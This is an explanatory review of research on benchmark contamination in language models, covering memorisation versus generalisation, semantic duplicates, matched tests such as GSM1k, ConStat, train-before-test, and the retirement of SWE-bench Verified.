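Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, by training them further on the puzzles, with 1,000 examples for most puzzle sizes. On the training puzzles with eight people, the score reached about 0.5, twice what an unreliable method of this kind could produce. Scores were generally lower on new puzzles, as we would expect if the models had memorised some of the training puzzles.

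Changing a statement in a puzzle usually lowered the models' accuracy more than changing only the puzzle's wording. The main exception was swapping the roles so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. The models solved almost none of the puzzles changed in this way. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. If so, this failure would come as much from general expectations as from memorised puzzles.

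### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

As the models memorised their training puzzles, they also became better at solving new ones. In the clearest case, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 puzzles with eight people, with only the answers and no reasoning steps. Its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from nearly 0 to 52%. Guessing would give 0.4%, because there are 256 ways to assign eight people to the two roles. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of them.

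Training on puzzles of one size also generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on the 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o mini solved about 90% of new puzzles with four or five people. Including the reasoning steps in training usually helped further.

The memorisation score rose during training even as the models became more consistent, which can happen because accuracy rose too. Suppose a model first solves 30% of its training puzzles and fails on 80% of those after a change, which gives a score of 0.24. Later it solves 90% and fails on 60% of those, which gives 0.54. The score has more than doubled, but the share of all training puzzles the model solves both before and after the change has also risen, from 6% to 36%.

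In a further test, Xie and colleagues made every training answer wrong by switching the roles of one or more people. Llama 3 8B still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct. But if each possible number of switches was equally likely, only 40% of the roles in a five-person puzzle would have been correct on average, fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing. Llama may have improved partly by learning how to set out an answer. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the answers for five-person puzzles were wrong, but it did when no more than half of them were.

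Xie and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model that had solved a puzzle would still solve it after a change. A simple classifier using the fine-tuned Llama model's internal activity on three-person puzzles predicted this correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the model processed the puzzles it would still solve somewhat differently from those it wouldn't.

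With one change to one puzzle, the score is either 0 or 1, so an intermediate score for a whole set is the proportion of puzzles that score 1. Xie and colleagues made six altered versions of each puzzle. Counting how many of these a model solves would give a finer measure, but it would not show whether the model partly remembers the puzzle or uses an unreliable method.

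## How near-copies of test questions raise benchmark scores

A drop in accuracy on altered questions is only indirect evidence that a model trained on the originals. To measure the effect of such training, researchers add test questions to the training data and see how much the score rises. They call it contamination when training data contains test items or close equivalents.

### Storing an answer without using it

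Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, tried this on BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it on Wikipedia articles mixed with sentences from film reviews, each followed by its correct rating on a five-point scale. Half of the test sentences went into the mixture and half stayed out. They then trained the model further to rate reviews, and compared the two halves at both stages:

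- Memorisation, in their sense, is how much more often the model fills in the right rating for sentences it has seen than for the others, before the further training.
- Exploitation is how much more often it rates the seen sentences correctly afterwards.

Memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40 when the training data had 200 copies of each sentence among 60 million tokens of Wikipedia. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was less than 1. In the second case, the model had stored some of the ratings, but they barely helped it rate reviews.

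The opposite happened when the copies appeared only in the first third of training. Exploitation reached 17 points and was higher than memorisation. A direct test for stored answers can therefore miss some answers that later raise the score.

### Copies, model size and later training

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They included some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and left out 10,000. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

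| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies gave the smallest model an advantage of 6 points and the largest an advantage of nearly 16. But the advantage shrinks when models train on more text, and developers now train most models on far more than the rule of thumb suggests. With 12 copies, the smallest model had an advantage of 18 points when it trained on twice the suggested amount, and no detectable advantage when it trained on 15 times that amount.

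Part of the reason is forgetting. Bordt and colleagues put all the copies into one stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After about five times the suggested amount, even 144 copies made no difference to accuracy. They also gave four copies to a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters, which gained 17 points and then lost 87% of that gain over the next 13% of its remaining training.

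Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later found similar results in *Train Once, Answer All*, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. The advantage was about 1 point for 4 copies and 19 points for 144. *The Contamination Paradox* explains this pattern by how much a model can store and how much storing the test would lower its training loss. That reduction in loss shrinks as the test becomes a smaller share of the training data.

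In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added translation tests to the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Copies spread evenly through training raised final scores more than copies bunched at any one point, and real contamination is more likely to be spread out. The larger model gained up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares a translation with a reference version. On average, its gains were 2.5 times those of the smaller model.

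Copies of test questions affect benchmarks that require a written solution differently, because a model that relies on memory has to reproduce many tokens without error. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models of up to 344 million parameters on between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores hardly changed with up to 10 copies, then jumped at about 100. Drawing tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

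When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains vanished, which suggests pure memorisation. However, models this small could solve almost none of the reworded problems even without contamination. A more capable model might learn something from leaked solutions that these models could not.

### Forgotten answers can come back

A model may still retain test answers after its score has returned to normal. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models with up to 4 billion parameters on a further 25 billion tokens, inserting five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions near the start. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as models trained on the same text without the copies.

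Both groups then went through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The post-training data contained no test questions, yet afterwards the contaminated models scored more than 2 points higher than the others in nearly every case.

Whether the advantage extended beyond the leaked benchmarks depended on the kind of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, a smaller advantage also appeared on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. These models had apparently learned something from the leaked questions that helped on other problems. However, the differences are small and the error bars don't include variation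 between training runs, so the comparison needs to be repeated.

### Do the other questions benefit?

Magar and Schwartz, like Bordt and colleagues, compared a model's scores on questions it had seen with its scores on questions it had not. If training on half of a benchmark also makes a model better at the other half, subtracting one score from the other removes the shared improvement. To detect that improvement, researchers need to compare the model with one trained on neither half.

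Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with extra passages and test questions inserted. With 100 billion tokens of training, a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on the inserted questions in three benchmarks. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) uses the same models to try out corrections to contaminated scores.

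The contaminated models mostly did no better than the clean ones on held-out questions from the same benchmarks. They did worse on WinoGrande, where a model has to work out which of two things a sentence refers to. Training on paraphrases of MMLU questions did not help with the originals either. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models only memorised the test questions because there were too few to learn a task from.

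### The same problem in different words

Those paraphrases had no effect, but in other experiments training on reworded questions has raised scores, and it is hard to detect. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared accuracy on original and paraphrased questions in models with known contamination. The gap was 0.187 for models trained on the original test but −0.091 for models trained on a paraphrase of it, so the comparison did not detect the contamination in the second group.

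Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied this problem in Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if it poses the same problem as a test item in different words, and they call training on such items soft contamination. One MBPP task, for example, asks for a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere. Olmo 3's training data contained a function for the same purpose in C-style code. (It has a bug, because 4/3 rounds down to 1 in that kind of code and the volume comes out too small.)

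They searched for duplicates as follows:

1. Convert each training text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its earlier training data.
2. For each test problem, find the training texts with the most similar embeddings.
3. Ask a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether each of these texts poses the same problem.
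4. Ask a language model to look again at selected matches, with the earlier reasoning supplied.

Embedding similarity alone would not have been enough to identify duplicates. Even among the closest matches, which scored above 0.8 on a scale where identical embeddings score 1, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

The search found duplicates of every problem in MBPP and of 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases do little to help a model recite a passage, but a model needs only the right answer to score on a benchmark.

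Developers usually filter their data by removing texts that share a long run of words with a test item. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed pairs, and all of them together removed 10.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues also checked the reports on nine model releases. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it gave no details.

### How much to trust the duplicate counts

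Spiesberger and colleagues labelled some pairs by hand and had the judge classify each ten times. On CodeForces, it never accepted an unrelated pair, but it missed about 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. On MBPP, it accepted unrelated pairs 4.5% of the time.

The judge checked many candidates for each problem, so even a 4.5% error rate could produce many false duplicates. With 100 unrelated candidates and independent errors, 99% of problems would have at least one. But the MBPP result does not depend on such errors, because the judge had already found a duplicate in the single closest text for 90% of the problems.

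The definition of a duplicate matters more. Under the final instructions for CodeForces, the judge was to count a training text as a duplicate if it supplied an important idea needed for a major part of the test problem. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the confirmed pairs by type, and the largest group was pairs of different problems that the same algorithm solves.

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
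|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Other | 3.5% | 13.0% |

One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string such as 11000010001. In the matching training text, the task is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, and a student who noticed this would deserve credit for the solution.

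I think a model that solves a test problem this way is generalising, even though the training data supplied the method. The 75.9% figure therefore includes many cases of a shared method as well as leaked questions.

### Dividing a gain into three parts

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark's items. They then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark, a related test that was not part of the fine-tuning. This design separates three parts of a gain:

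- The part specific to the trained items is accuracy on the trained half minus accuracy on the untrained half.
- The part shared across the benchmark is accuracy on the untrained half minus accuracy before fine-tuning.
- The part carried further is the change in accuracy on the control benchmark.

The first two add up to the total gain on the trained items if the halves are equally hard. The third shows whether the shared improvement extends beyond the benchmark. It can't be subtracted from the others because the control's questions are different and not equally difficult. When scores improve on the untrained items but not on the control, Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation.

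The table gives each part in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Specific to trained items | Shared across benchmark | Change in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 0.6 | 21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | New stories from the same clues | −0.4 | 20.2 | +1.0 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 14.2 | 2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 1.5 | 7.2 | +11.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 5.0 | 6.5 | −0.6 |
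| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 3.0 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

### Murder mysteries

The MuSR items are long murder mysteries, each built from a tree of clues, and the model has to say which of two suspects is guilty. Fine-tuning on exact copies of some stories raised Olmo 3's accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on those stories and to 87.3% on stories that were not in the fine-tuning data. The two scores are nearly equal, so almost none of the gain is memorisation.

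Fresh mysteries of the same type, not copied from any test, should have helped Olmo 3 as much on the stories it hadn't trained on as copies of other test items did. It probably learned a way of solving such mysteries, because it trained on reasoning written by a stronger model and its accuracy followed that model's. After three passes over the exact copies, it reached 87.1% with reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%, and 82.5% with reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%.

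The control was True Detective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 stayed at about 28%, close to chance. These puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show, so the unchanged score is weak evidence that the new skill was confined to MuSR.

### Programs and logic puzzles

The results on MBPP were almost the reverse. Exact copies added 16.6 points on trained problems and only 2.4 on untrained ones, so most of the gain was memorisation. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on trained problems and 7.2 on untrained ones, and accuracy on the control, HumanEval, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. This improvement does not count as shallow because it extended beyond MBPP.

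The duplicates may have been better teaching material than the originals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them as alternative solutions to each problem, instructed to use a different approach each time and to explain every line in a comment. The comparison therefore changes the variety and quality of the examples as well as their wording. Each MBPP accuracy also has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a gain of 7.2 points could be partly or wholly due to chance.

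The exception is ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which a solver uses clues to work out, say, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Exact copies raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on puzzles included in training and to 43.4% on those left out, but paraphrases had little effect. Duplicates that combined shuffled clues, new categories and new wording lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 8.9 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that these changes together moved the puzzles and their worked solutions too far from the test.

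This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic during reinforcement learning, so it had already seen many of the "untrained" puzzles. The control was also unlike the logic puzzles, since it was a set of school science questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on texts that had similar embeddings to test items but were not duplicates. Accuracy hardly changed on MuSR or MBPP and fell to 22.9% on ZebraLogic, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the gains.

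### A dose based on real data

These experiments trained a model intensively on one benchmark. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in Olmo 3's data. Among the 0.1% of texts most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates of it, so these duplicates made up about 4 in every 10,000 texts.

They then applied this rate to MuSR. They made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 stories and mixed the resulting 500 items with 9,500 ordinary fine-tuning examples. A second set of 10,000 examples contained no MuSR stories, and a third contained four exact copies of each story in place of the semantic duplicates. They fine-tuned three models on each set for ten passes. The table shows the models' accuracy on the other 125 stories.

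| Model | Before | Clean set | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the untrained stories by 10 to 11 points compared with the clean set. After ten passes, accuracy on these stories did not differ significantly between semantic duplicates and exact copies in any of the three models.

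Qwen3.5 answered all the questions about the trained stories correctly after training on exact copies, compared with 77.6% after training on semantic duplicates. With exact copies, about 25 points of its gain were specific to the trained stories, whereas Olmo 3 had shown almost no such specific gain in the earlier MuSR experiment. Repetition may explain the difference, since training included each story 40 times, with four copies in each of ten passes.

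The result for Olmo 3 is weaker than it looks in the table. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4% on the untrained stories and the contaminated one 56.5%. The clean model then fell to 51.0% while the contaminated one rose to 62.4%, so more than half of the final 11.4-point gap came from the clean model getting worse. The contaminated model's final score is 5 points above the clean model's score after five passes. The Qwen results do not have this problem, because the clean Qwen models scored higher at the end than at the start.

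The rate of duplication is also less realistic than it seems. Olmo 3's post-training data contained no duplicates of MuSR, so the rate comes from easy programming tasks, which people write about far more often than this kind of mystery. And although each story had only 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, one example in 20 was a MuSR mystery. That total is the relevant figure for the untrained stories, because practice on any of the others can improve the model's score on them.

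By comparison, all the inserted text made up less than one in a thousand of the Hubble models' training tokens. This difference may help explain why the MuSR models improved on questions they had not trained on, while the Hubble models mostly did not. The MuSR models also trained on worked reasoning, which would make it easier to learn a method.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own concern about shallow generalisation. Developers may aim to include every common task in training, and a model trained widely on a task may serve its users well even if the skill does not carry over to other tasks. They reply that developers with this aim should say so openly, and that even very thorough training may not be equivalent to the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

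The gains may not be the same size for the leading models. The three models in the MuSR test have 7 to 9 billion parameters and started at around 50%, which left plenty of room to improve. Claude Opus 4.5 already scored 91.6% on the same mysteries, so contamination could add at most 8.4 points. But harder benchmarks leave more room, and the leading models' training data may contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's, because developers now often deliberately generate reworded versions of existing text.

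## How to read a benchmark score when memorisation is partial

A benchmark score can support narrow or broad claims. A score of 80% might show only that the model succeeds on these particular items, or it might show that the model would succeed on new items of the same kind, or that it has the wider skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The narrowest claim is true however the model got its answers, but it is rarely of interest because researchers already know the answers to the test items.

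Whether the broader claims hold depends on what the model learned from any test material in its training data.

| What the model learned | These items | New items of the same kind | Wider skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| A method that works only within the benchmark | Supported | Supported | Not supported |
| A method that also works on related tests | Supported | Supported | Supported as far as those tests reach |

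This applies even to tests of factual knowledge, which are meant to measure stored facts. A quiz samples a few thousand facts from a much larger number, and a model that has memorised the quiz may have stored few of the others.

Most real scores reflect both memorisation and generalisation, so a score may still be informative if some test items leaked into the training data. The leaked items may account for only a few points, or for none if the model has forgotten them.

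Filtering the training data doesn't guarantee that a benchmark score is valid. Standard filters missed most of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found, and filtering doesn't stop developers from trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best benchmark score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmark design, warns that such selection can gradually fit methods to a popular test even when everyone acts in good faith.

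### Writing a matching test

The most direct check is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 school word problems written by people without help from a language model.

A fall in scores means little if the new test is harder. The writers therefore worked from GSM8K examples and aimed for the same number of solution steps. The researchers then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. They checked the match in three ways:

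- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two older models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both tests. This is the weakest check, because neither model could solve many problems of either kind.

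Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on it, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model that solves about 60% of the problems, the gap between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 2 points. A small gap in one model could therefore be chance, but a similar gap throughout a family of models is harder to attribute to chance.

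Even the models with large gaps had learned to solve new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Leaked questions explain only part of the gaps. Models that gave the GSM8K test questions a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A Mistral-based model had one of the largest gaps even though it gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen model versions by their GSM8K scores.

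A model with no gap may still have been trained on the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered the data for that model alone. More plausibly, the model had learned the skill well enough to answer the questions without relying on memorised answers.

Researchers have since rebuilt other tests. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, cite MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU with strict precautions against leaks, on which models score lower and rank in a different order. The lower scores alone could mean that the new questions are harder.

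### Correcting for difficulty

If the new test is harder, researchers can estimate by how much from a model known to have seen neither test. Suppose three models get these scores:

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop | Unexplained drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 16 |
| B | 74 | 70 | 4 | 0 |
| Model that saw neither test | 72 | 68 | 4 | – |

The third model's drop suggests that the new test is 4 points harder. This accounts for all of B's drop but leaves 16 points of A's unexplained. A leads B by 6 points on the old test but trails by 10 on the new one.

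If each test has 1,000 questions, the standard error of A's unexplained drop is about 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With 100 questions in each, the standard error is about 9 points, and a 16-point drop would be only suggestive.

The 16 points include the effect of anything that helped A on the old questions but not on the new ones, whether stored answers or something less direct. They don't include the effect of a method that works throughout the benchmark, like the one Olmo 3 probably learned for the MuSR murder mysteries, because it would help on the new questions too. A matched test can therefore support a claim about new questions of the same kind, but a claim about the wider skill requires a different kind of test.

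The correction also has to vary with a model's ability, so subtracting the same 4 points from every score is too simple. When the tests are multiple-choice, a model that answers at random scores about the same on both, and so does a model that answers every question correctly. Estimating how the correction varies takes more than one comparison model.

### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this comparison into a statistical test:

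1. Give both tests to about 20 comparison models, and add an imaginary model that guesses.
2. Rank the scores on each test separately and pair those of equal rank, so that the third-best score on the new test goes with the third-best on the old one.
3. Fit a smooth curve through these pairs. For any score on the new test, the curve gives the expected score on the old test.
4. Subtract the expected score from the one that the model under suspicion actually got.
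5. Repeat the calculation with random resamples of the questions and comparison models to see how much the result could vary by chance.

In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model gets 60% on the new test. From that score, the curve predicts 37% on the old test, but the model gets 72%, so its old-test score is inflated by 35 points. They call any such inflation "contamination", even if no test items leaked.

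The choice of new test determines what the result means. If the new test rewords the old one, inflation suggests that the model had stored the original wording. If it has new questions of the same kind, inflation suggests that the model had learned something specific to the old questions. If it is another benchmark for the same skill, inflation may mean that the model's ability is narrow.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models they had deliberately trained on test questions or paraphrases of them. Using new questions generated by GPT-4 Turbo, the method detected 98% of these models, and its estimates of score inflation closely followed the true amounts. Among public models, Mistral 7B scored 39% on GSM8K, about 8 points above what the curve predicted. This agrees with the GSM1k results for the Mistral family, although the two studies used different new questions.

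Comparisons between different benchmarks are harder to interpret. Phi-2's GSM8K score seemed inflated by 36 points when the comparison was MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. But a model can write out its working on GSM8K, whereas on MathQA it had to choose immediately between given answers. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference in format caused the gap.

The method assumes that the comparison models' scores are mostly sound. If they were all inflated to the same extent, the curve would include that inflation and the method would detect nothing. It also assumes that models of similar ability score about the same on a test they haven't memorised, which may not be true of a model with unusual strengths. GPT-4 Turbo probably does better than other models on questions it wrote itself, so its results are unreliable.

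### Practising for the test

A model can have an advantage on a benchmark without having seen any of the questions. For example, its developers may have trained it on many multiple-choice questions or chosen training text that resembles the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select such text deliberately, by ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions.

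Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly propose giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them.

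Researchers tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computation, by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before retesting them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before retesting them on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the newer models no longer had a significant lead on either benchmark.

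For MMLU, there is good evidence that the lead came from practice with the format. The model is usually shown four options and picks one, but researchers can instead leave out the list and check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead on MMLU when tested this way. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no lead in the standard format, which doesn't list the options, but led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions were made multiple-choice. Leaked answers would not easily explain why the lead depended on the format.

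The GSM8K result is less clear, because 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics as well as the format of a test. The newer models may have had a real advantage in mathematics that the older ones gained through the extra training. Equal scores after that training therefore don't show that the newer models' lead was superficial.

Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the computation used, but after practice all three model families followed nearly the same trend.

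Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two benchmarks by checking whether both put each pair of models in the same order. Equal practice raised the average agreement from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered 88% of pairs the same way on average, up from 76%. Some of the agreement may reflect model size, since the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest.

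One difficulty is deciding what the models should practise on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice data. Their alternative gives a model one solved example and then the test questions without answers. The model attempts each question many times, and training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer.

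They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The reported lead of the fine-tuned versions over the original, 27 points on average, almost entirely disappeared. A version trained on solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so some fine-tuning had added more than familiarity with the test.

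### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Several of these problems occurred together in SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming. Its 500 tasks are based on real problems reported in 12 public Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and changes the code to fix it. Automatic tests, which the model can't see, check the result.

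OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two separate reasons: faulty tests and models' exposure to the benchmark during training.

The faulty tests would be a problem even if no model had memorised anything. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI selected the ones o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks that weren't reviewed may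 contain more faults.

To check whether three models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them while questioning the models, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

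Exposure can also help a model get past a faulty test. In one task from Django, a popular tool for building websites, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly when Django had introduced it. A better programmer who had never seen Django's later code could easily have failed the tests.

OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. Its evidence shows that exposure occurred, but not how many points it added. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would account for about 6 points if every one of those solutions depended on recall. Recall may have helped on other tasks too, or the model may have been able to solve them without it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so even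 a modest effect could make recent progress hard to interpret.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) distinguishes three levels of recall: which files a fix changed, the idea behind it, and the actual code or tests. Each model showed some sign of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, but recalled code or tests on far fewer (at least 18%).

Naming the right file is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can often guess the file. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for tasks from other projects.

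### What to do with leaked items

Evaluators can drop the items that a model seems to have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did this when it reported coding scores for Claude Opus 4.7. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models no credit for leaked items, which lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. It also found that some models could reproduce whole test questions and answers even before post-training.

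The two corrections can give very different scores. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 items leaked, and a model gets all 20 right along with 60 of the other 80. Its raw score is 80%. Dropping the leaked items makes it 75% (60 out of 80), while counting them as wrong makes it 60%. The lower figure is right only if the model would have failed every leaked item without having seen it. Dropping the items is fairer if they are about as hard as the rest, though popular, easy problems may be the most likely to leak.

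Models also differ in how much they copy, so leaks can affect rankings as well as scores. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models write whole programs that were already public, and measured how much of the models' code matched the original in runs of 12 tokens. For each of three recent Claude models, more than half of the code matched on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models had no tasks with that much matching code. The measure doesn't show whether the Claude models would have failed those tasks without copying.

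### Private, dated and refreshed tests

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and the leading models now solve almost all of those that remain. V2's new rules stop models from looking up solutions during the test, but they can't undo what models memorised in training.

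A private test, whose questions are secret and ideally written from scratch, offers more protection. Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k's questions secret at first, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has experts write programming tasks instead of taking them from public projects. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, and testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company.

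A dated test uses only questions written after a model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised their answers from that data. The protection is temporary. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other websites, where later models may train on them. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes "living benchmarks", which replace their questions regularly, as a response to contamination. But if the new questions are harder than the old ones, scores will fall even if the models haven't changed. The organisers can correct for this by retesting some older models on each new set.

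*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one wrong option from multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply its wording. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks, but they still guessed some options correctly, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that a model has seen a question, which weakens Reddy and Karmakar's finding, based on similar tests, that six models had memorised most of the MMLU questions sampled.

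New questions also don't prevent models from practising the format or learning a method that works only on that type of question.

### When a narrow skill is enough

Many users don't need a broadly skilled model. Someone who maintains a Django website wants a model that fixes Django bugs, and may not care whether it would do as well on an unfamiliar system. For this user, a model that knows Django's history in detail may be better than a more versatile one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, whose method gives models extra practice, similarly accept that scores without it remain useful for judging how well a model works as it is.

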